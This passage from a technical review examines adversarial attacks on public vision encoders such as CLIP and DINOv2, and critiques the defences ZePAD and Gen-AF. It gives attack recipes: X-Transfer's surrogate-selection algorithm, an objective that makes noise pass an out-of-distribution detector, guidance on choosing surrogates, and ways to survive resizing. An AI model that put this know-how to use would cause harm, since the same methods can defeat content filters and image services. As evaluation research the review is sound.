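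ZePAD's largest average gain in clean accuracy is 32.0 points, on ANIMALS10 with ImageNet encoders. With the same encoders, it gains 29.2 points on SVHN. These gains are over a model the paper calls only "baseline", which appears from its scores to be a frozen encoder with a new head. With CIFAR10 encoders, the baseline averages 66% on SVHN, while the standard-training models in the Gen-AF paper average 93% and ZePAD reaches 95%. ZePAD's gain there is therefore about 28 points over the baseline but only about 2 over a normally trained model. On traffic signs, ZePAD beats the baseline by 15 points but only equals standard training, at about 95%.

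On the photographs of animals, again with CIFAR10 encoders, ZePAD reaches 98%, compared with 89% for the baseline and 80% for standard training. But ZePAD, unlike the baseline, includes an encoder trained on the downstream images, and the ablation doesn't test that encoder on its own. If that encoder alone matched the full system on clean images, the public encoders would add robustness at best, and the developer could avoid much of the attack by not using them.

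The claim that older defences reduce clean accuracy also rests on a faulty comparison. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* states that Gen-AF reduces clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. In Gen-AF's own tables, 81.99% is the accuracy before the defence for a SimCLR encoder pretrained on CIFAR10, and 68.69% is the accuracy after the defence for one pretrained on ImageNet. Gen-AF raised accuracy for both encoders, from 81.99% to 82.14% for the CIFAR10 one and from 62.81% to 68.69% for the ImageNet one.

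ZePAD only partly achieves its second aim, hardening once for many tasks. After hardening on CIFAR10, its average accuracy under AdvEncoder was 73% on STL10 and 74% on ANIMALS10, but 59% on SVHN, 55% on traffic signs and 51% on the 20-class ImageNet task. The last three accuracies are well above an undefended model's 13% to 33%, but 11 to 28 points lower than when ZePAD was hardened on the task's own images.

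ZePAD can also flag a picture as attacked when the hardened encoders are at least 0.1 more confident than the clean one. This identified 83% of pictures correctly on CIFAR10 and 64% on SVHN.

### Adversarially tuned CLIP encoders

In another ZePAD experiment, the developer adversarially fine-tuned two CLIP encoders, a ResNet-101 and a ViT-B/32, on CIFAR10 and used them as the two hardened encoders. Average accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 80% on CIFAR10, from 57% to 92% on STL10 and from 57% to 97% on ANIMALS10. Clean accuracy was between 94% and 99%.

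These results are weak evidence about attacks on CLIP. The undefended figures are the same as those for small ResNet-18 encoders in the main tests, so the attacker apparently computed the perturbations on those encoders rather than on CLIP. The defended system used two CLIP models and a locally trained encoder. The experiment therefore mostly shows that a perturbation made for a small network does little harm to a large, different one. Testing whether adversarial tuning protected the CLIP encoders would require an attack computed on them.

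Huang and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained CLIP classifiers, but their method uses a large pool of other encoders. In a decisive test modelled on the XCiT experiment, the attacker would download the adversarially trained CLIP encoder itself, compute perturbations on it and apply them to classifiers that developers built on it.

### Attackers who adapt

Defences against adversarial examples often look strong until they face an adaptive attacker, who designs the perturbation with the defence in mind. It therefore matters what the attackers in these experiments knew and could access.

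| Experiment | Where the attacker computed the perturbation | What the attacker lacked |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT | The hardened public encoder | The fine-tuned weights and the head |
| Training against PAP or DTA | The original public encoder | The hardened weights and the head |
| Gen-AF | The original public encoder | The hardened weights and the head |
| ZePAD, main tests | One original public encoder | The second public encoder, the hardened weights, the clean encoder and the heads |
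| ZePAD, "white-box" tests | Both original public encoders | The hardened weights, the clean encoder and the heads |

A white-box attacker normally has the complete victim model, but in ZePAD's white-box tests the attacker knows only which two public encoders the developer started from. Clean accuracy in these tests was below the baseline on three of the six datasets, by 0.5 to 2 points on average, so the defence did not always achieve zero sacrifice of accuracy, even in the paper's own comparison.

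Knowing the second encoder clearly helped the attacker only on the 20-class ImageNet task, where average accuracy under AdvEncoder fell from 62% in the main tests to 52%. Accuracy there was only 31% for one pair of encoders, SwAV and MoCo v2+. On SVHN and CIFAR10, average accuracy was slightly higher than in the main tests, at 89% compared with 87% and 80% compared with 78%. Raising the perturbation budget from 10/255 to 16/255 helped the attacker more, cutting ZePAD's average accuracy over five encoders on CIFAR10 from 79% to 58%.

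An attacker could do much more without learning anything about the victim's task. The code for Gen-AF is public, so the attacker can harden the public encoder on unrelated labelled images and compute perturbations on the hardened copy. A perturbation that works on several copies, each hardened on different data, is more likely to work on the victim's encoder than one computed on a single copy. Hardening is fairly quick, since one pass through STL10's training images with Gen-AF took about 21 seconds, a third of the time TRADES needed. Against ZePAD, the attacker could also train a few clean encoders and choose a loss that makes them confidently wrong.

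This might not succeed. Arakelyan and colleagues found that attacks on the public encoder alone were generally better than attacks on proxy models built with limited knowledge of the victim. But Gen-AF and ZePAD train victims to resist perturbations from the public encoder, and the victims in that study had no such training. Until someone runs such an attack, the high accuracies of Gen-AF and ZePAD show only how well they resist PAP, AdvEncoder and similar universal patterns in their published form. Neither defence was tested against a per-image attack such as DTA, although DTA was much stronger than PAP on most ordinary encoders.

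## Attacks when the victim uses a different encoder, and tests on deployed services

Most experiments give the attacker the exact encoder the victim started from. Developers rarely announce which encoder a product uses, so a real attacker may have to guess. A wrong guess can make an attack much less likely to succeed. For example, the universal patterns in *One Perturbation is Enough* rarely worked on image-text models other than CLIP.

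Theory is of little help when the victim's encoder was trained separately from the public one. If the victim fine-tuned the public encoder, the attacker can approximate the victim's embedding by expanding around the public weights. That doesn't work for separately trained encoders, which share no starting weights and may produce embeddings of different lengths. A perturbation transfers between them only if both respond to the same pixel changes. They might, since they learned from similar photographs, but only experiments can show how often.

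An attacker can make an informed guess about which encoder the victim uses. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, point out that few organizations can afford to train such encoders and that developers download them from the same few websites. In June 2023, a handful of CLIP models accounted for most downloads of the ten most popular zero-shot classifiers on Hugging Face.

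### Transfer between self-supervised encoders

Zhou and colleagues tested AdvEncoder's universal perturbation on encoders that differed from the attacker's in pretraining dataset (CIFAR10 or ImageNet) or in training method. They conclude that the attack transfers effectively across both, but give the results only in charts. The test was also easy, because the victim's task was classifying traffic signs, one of AdvEncoder's easiest targets.

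Pulfer and colleagues compared 18 vision transformers and found much less transfer. At their usual 40 decibels, an attack on one encoder rarely worked on another. Attacks transferred more often between encoders of different sizes trained with the same method, but not consistently.

The next test used a stronger perturbation of 32 decibels, which typically changes pixel values by about 6.4 steps out of 255, up from 2.5. The attacker, who did not know the classification task, computed it on a base-size iBOT encoder, whose training combines DINO's method with masked images. The table shows the accuracy of ten-class Imagenette classifiers built on iBOT and on three other base-size encoders.

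| Attack computed on iBOT | iBOT | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 75.1% | 49.5% | 85.5% |
| PGD-type attack with momentum | 5.1% | 50.5% | 38.3% | 80.0% |
| SIA | 0.5% | 17.9% | 13.5% | 39.2% |

PGD made the iBOT classifier useless but lowered the DINOv2 classifier's accuracy by only 5 points. SIA, which works on randomly distorted copies of the image, lowered it by 51 points. The two attacks were almost equally strong on iBOT, so an attack's success on the encoder it was crafted on is a poor guide to how well it transfers. Momentum, which keeps each step partly in the direction of earlier steps, helped less than SIA.

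Knowing the task helped PGD transfer to other encoders but made it slightly less effective on iBOT itself. When PGD attacked a complete iBOT classifier, accuracy on MSN fell to 63.3%, compared with 75.1% when it attacked iBOT without the classification head. One plausible reason is that a head trained on ImageNet classes steers the attack towards features that any good encoder needs for those classes, while an attack on the embedding may exploit quirks of iBOT. This can't be the full explanation, because SIA transferred slightly better without the head.

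### Fooling the detector that rejects unfamiliar images

A pet classifier built on CLIP will assign a breed even to a photo of a lorry. Developers can add an out-of-distribution detector to reject images that seem not to belong to the task. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that classifiers built on large public encoders will almost surely need one. They attack the detector by trying to make it reject images that belong to the task and accept images that don't.

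Their detector for zero-shot classifiers converts the similarities between the image and the class sentences into probabilities and uses the highest as its score. The system rejects images that score below a threshold, which they set so that 95% of ordinary images from the task pass.

The attack on ordinary images lowers the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the attacked and clean images. It uses 20 PGD-type steps with momentum and randomly resizes the image during the search. The perturbation budget is 16/255, compared with 10/255 in most other papers. The attacker needs no class names or training images.

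The tests covered eight CLIP encoders, three from OpenAI and five from LAION, a non-profit group. Two of the LAION encoders are ConvNeXt models, which are convolutional, and the other six encoders are vision transformers. Each cell below gives zero-shot accuracy on the attacker's encoder, then the average on the other CLIP encoders.

| Encoders the attacker used | Pets | Food | ImageNet, 20 classes | ImageNet, 100 classes |
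|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images, range over the eight) | 86–94% | 80–92% | 90–93% | 83–91% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 7%, 58% | 0%, 20% | 8%, 70% | 3%, 56% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 2%, 50% | 0%, 18% | 2%, 63% | 1%, 51% |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 1%, 32% | 0%, 14% | 1%, 53% | 0%, 41% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0%, 16% | 0%, 6% | 3%, 40% | 1%, 27% |
| LAION ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 | –, 8% | –, 2% | –, 26% | –, 15% |
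| The same two and DINOv2 ViT-B | –, 4% | –, 2% | –, 21% | –, 10% |

When the attacker used the same encoder as the victim, accuracy fell to 8% or less in every case. When the encoders differed, accuracy ranged from 6% to 70%, depending on the task and the attacker's choice of encoder. LAION's ViT-H/14, the largest transformer in the set, was the best single choice on all four tasks. Using several encoders together strengthened the attack further, and adding DINOv2 improved it against CLIP models even though DINOv2 was trained without captions.

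An attacker can use these numbers to decide whether to target one encoder or two. On the 20-class task, if the attacker uses only ViT-H/14 and has a 30% chance of having guessed the victim's encoder, the victim's expected accuracy is 0.3 × 2.7% + 0.7 × 39.8%, or about 29%. The two-encoder attack lowers accuracy to 26% even when both guesses are wrong. Targeting one encoder is better only if the chance of guessing correctly is roughly 40% or higher.

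Attackers often need a larger perturbation budget when they guess the victim's encoder wrong. Inkawhich and colleagues found that an attack crafted on the victim's own encoder often needed only about half the budget to do as much damage as a 16/255 attack crafted on a different one. Architecture also matters, since attacks crafted on transformers fooled a CLIP transformer more easily than they fooled the larger ConvNeXt encoder. Random noise at 16/255 had very little effect.

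#### From CLIP to DINOv2 and SWAG

Inkawhich and colleagues also attacked linear probes for the pets task on two encoders that are not CLIP models, DINOv2 ViT-L and SWAG ViT-L. The SWAG encoder learned from weak labels, such as hashtags on photographs. The table shows the probes' accuracy under attack.

| Encoders the attacker used | DINOv2 ViT-L probe | SWAG ViT-L probe |
|---|---|---|
| Two LAION CLIP encoders | 38.1% | 11.0% |
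| DINOv2 ViT-B | 3.2% | 14.7% |
| SWAG ViT-B | 70.3% | 10.6% |
| Two CLIP encoders and DINOv2 ViT-B | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Two CLIP encoders and SWAG ViT-B | 30.6% | 4.8% |

When the attacker knew that the victim used DINOv2, but not which size, perturbations crafted on a smaller version were almost as effective as those crafted on the victim's exact encoder. Perturbations from the CLIP encoders also did serious damage to DINOv2, though far less than those from the smaller DINOv2. Transfer was stronger from DINOv2 to SWAG than in the other direction. Perturbations from DINOv2 left the SWAG probe with 15% accuracy, while those from SWAG left the DINOv2 probe with 70%.

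Inkawhich and colleagues believed they were the first to observe transfer between such different encoders, and they suggest that the encoders' features are partly aligned. Pulfer and colleagues' weak results on DINOv2 don't contradict this, because they used a smaller perturbation and a single source encoder. The figures date from July 2023, so they don't directly apply to newer encoders.

#### Making noise look familiar

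The opposite attack starts from an image of random noise and makes the detector accept it. The attacker needs the name of one class on the victim's list. With g as the image encoder and t as the embedding of a sentence naming that class, the attack maximizes

sim(g(x + δ), t) − 0.25 · sim(g(x + δ), g(x))

The first part pulls the noise towards the class, and the second pushes it away from where it began, which improves transfer. Inkawhich and colleagues ran 500 steps on LAION's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 and made 1,000 images for each test. When the victim also used ViT-H/14, every image received the chosen label and passed the detector. When the victim used OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 77.8% of the images for the pets task received the chosen label and 69.4% passed the detector. On the 20-class task, 94.0% received the chosen label and 82.6% passed the detector.

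The results show that the detector offers no protection against a deliberate attack. But the images look like structured noise, so they are suited only to attacking a system that no person monitors. Inkawhich and colleagues left attacks that start from a natural photograph for future work.

### X-Transfer and the choice of surrogate encoders

An attacker can compute one pattern on many surrogates (stand-ins for the victim's encoder) at once, but each extra surrogate adds computation. Huang and colleagues designed X-Transfer to get the benefit of a large pool while using only a few surrogates at each step. The method treats the choice of surrogates as a bandit problem, balancing the use of those that have worked well so far against trying others to learn how well they work.

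1. Give every encoder in the pool a score, and pick the k encoders with the highest scores.
2. Add the current pattern to a batch of ImageNet images. For each picked encoder, compute the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean embeddings.
3. Average these similarities over the picked encoders. Move every value of the pattern by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the average, and cut the result back to the budget of 12/255.
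4. Update the picked encoders' scores and return to step 1.

The score of encoder i is

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is a running average of the encoder's similarity, nᵢ is how often the attack has picked it, and n is the number of picks so far. A high R means the pattern doesn't yet fool the encoder. The second term is larger for encoders that the attack has picked less often. Suppose n is 10,000. An encoder with an average similarity of 0.3 and 1,000 picks scores 0.44, while one with a similarity of 0.2 and 100 picks scores 0.63. The attack picks the second because it has tried that encoder less often, even though the pattern already fools it better.

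The table shows the relative loss of performance as the pool grows. The zero-shot and retrieval columns are averages over nine CLIP-type victims outside the pool. The caption columns show the loss on COCO photographs for two language models that process images with a CLIP-type encoder.

| Encoders in the pool | Picked per step | Zero-shot classification | Finding a text with an image | BLIP-2 captions | LLaVA captions |
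|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48% | 42% | 19% | 9% |
| 16 | 4 | 69% | 64% | 45% | 21% |
| 32 | 8 | 74% | 70% | 53% | 24% |
| 64 | 16 | 76% | 72% | 64% | 30% |

Most of the gain against classifiers comes from the first 16 encoders. Captioning models keep getting worse as the pool grows, but the perturbation is far from universally effective. On MiniGPT-4, another such model, the 64-encoder perturbation removed only 4% of the accuracy on questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

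The scoring rule matters less than the size of the encoder pool. Picking encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave an average loss of 66.9%, against 69.2% with the scores. That 2.3-point difference is much smaller than the 21 points gained by going from one encoder to 16, though Huang and colleagues call the random version significantly poorer. Picking a single encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16 at every step and took 0.3 days of GPU time instead of 8.0.

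The attack most often picked vision transformers, especially large ones trained on large datasets, because they were harder to fool. Patterns computed on ResNets worked poorly against transformers, while patterns computed on transformers also worked against convolutional networks. An attacker with time for only one surrogate should therefore choose a transformer. This agrees with the results of Inkawhich and colleagues. The choice of images used to compute the pattern made little difference.

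#### Work since X-Transfer

*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests a universal patch for infrared images. It computes each patch on one of four encoders (OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 and EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14) and applies it unchanged to all four. Patches from OpenAI's CLIP succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on that encoder, depending on the attacker's dataset, and 31% to 51% of the time on average across victims. If that average includes OpenAI's own encoder, the other three average between 8% and 36%.

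Patches from MetaCLIP averaged only 13% to 28%. Those from EVA-CLIP, the largest of the four encoders, reached 27% to 80% even on EVA-CLIP itself. An attacker using a visible patch therefore still has to guess which encoder the victim uses.

*LAMP* (2026) reports success rates of about 73% against Mantis-CLIP, a model that answers questions about several images together. X-Transfer reached 23% to 30% against the same model. The difference is a fair measure of progress only if both attackers knew equally little about the encoder inside Mantis-CLIP.

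### Tests on commercial services

Most papers on public-encoder attacks test only models that the researchers built or downloaded themselves, so there is much less evidence from commercial services than from laboratories.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) presents UnivIntruder, an attack that computes a universal targeted perturbation using only a public CLIP model. The paper tested it on the image-search services of Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack's success rate on the paper's "general-ASR" measure was highest on Baidu, at up to 84%. On its "special-ASR" measure, the rate exceeded 40% on every service.

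UnivIntruder and the older transferable attacks in that test all fooled a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, a common laboratory victim, but only UnivIntruder fooled every commercial service. Success against a laboratory classifier was therefore a poor guide to success against these products.

The experiment can't show why UnivIntruder worked. The paper suggests that Baidu, which classifies the whole image directly, may use a network similar to CLIP. If so, the 84% would be due more to guessing the right kind of encoder than to transfer between different ones. Outsiders can't check this because the companies' models are private. The result shows that a perturbation made on a public encoder can disrupt a real product, but not that any of the four products was built on one.

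The paper also reports attacks on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, closed OpenAI models that accept images. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) is a later study of attacks on closed models.

Tests by researchers also don't show that criminals use these attacks. Zhou and colleagues, Inkawhich and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues base their arguments about what an attacker could do on their own experiments, not on recorded attacks. Real attacks would be hard to recognise, because a wrong answer caused by a faint perturbation looks to the operator like an ordinary mistake. Trying an attack takes little effort, though. Huang and colleagues have published X-TransferBench, a collection of universal patterns, so an attacker doesn't have to compute one.

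### What a laboratory success rate omits

In a typical experiment, the researchers know the encoder's input size and add the perturbation at that size. A deployed service resizes, crops and often compresses uploaded images in ways the attacker doesn't know.

Resizing can erase a perturbation's fine detail. Suppose a service shrinks a 448 by 448 picture to the encoder's 224 by 224 input by averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels. Changes of +10, −10, −10 and +10 within a block cancel out, while a change of +10 to all four pixels survives in full. An attacker who knows the procedure can compute the perturbation at 224 by 224 and copy each value to all four pixels of a block, and the service's averaging will then restore it exactly. But if the service first shrinks the picture to 256 by 256 and then crops the centre, each new pixel covers 1.75 old ones in each direction, so neighbouring values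 blend.

Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their attack isn't robust to resizing and flipping, and they say this limits its real-world impact. A developer could make some of these changes with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Flipping every image horizontally lowered the accuracy of their DINOv2 classifier from 96.3% to 95.9%, while shrinking images to 98 by 98 pixels lowered it to 88.5%. They don't report how much accuracy each change restores on attacked images.

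Attackers can prepare for unknown processing by distorting the image while they search for the perturbation, as SIA does and as Inkawhich and colleagues do with random resizing. This uses up some of the perturbation budget, because the pattern has to work under many conditions. The tests on image-search services show that a perturbation can survive real processing, at least at 16/255. They are not evidence that this holds at 3/255 or 8/255, the limits used for many of the most impressive laboratory results.

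An attack that lowers accuracy may cause few wrong answers if the system rejects suspicious images. When Inkawhich and colleagues attacked LAION's ViT-H/14 on the pets task using the victim's own encoder, accuracy fell to 0.2%, which most papers would report as an almost perfect attack. But 98.7% of the attacked images also fell below the detector's threshold, so a system that rejected those would have given a wrong breed for at most 1.3%. This would still help an attacker who wants to stop the system from working, but someone trying to get a forbidden photograph past a content filter would fail if rejected images go to a human reviewer.

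An attack that lowers accuracy more doesn't always trigger the detector more often. Perturbations from LAION's ViT-B/32 left that encoder with 1.0% accuracy on pets, yet 31% of the images passed the detector, nearly all with a wrong label. On the other CLIP encoders, the same perturbations left 32% accuracy, but only about 16% of the images passed. An attack that fully controls one encoder may push an image all the way into another class, where the detector accepts it, while a weaker transferred attack may leave it between classes.
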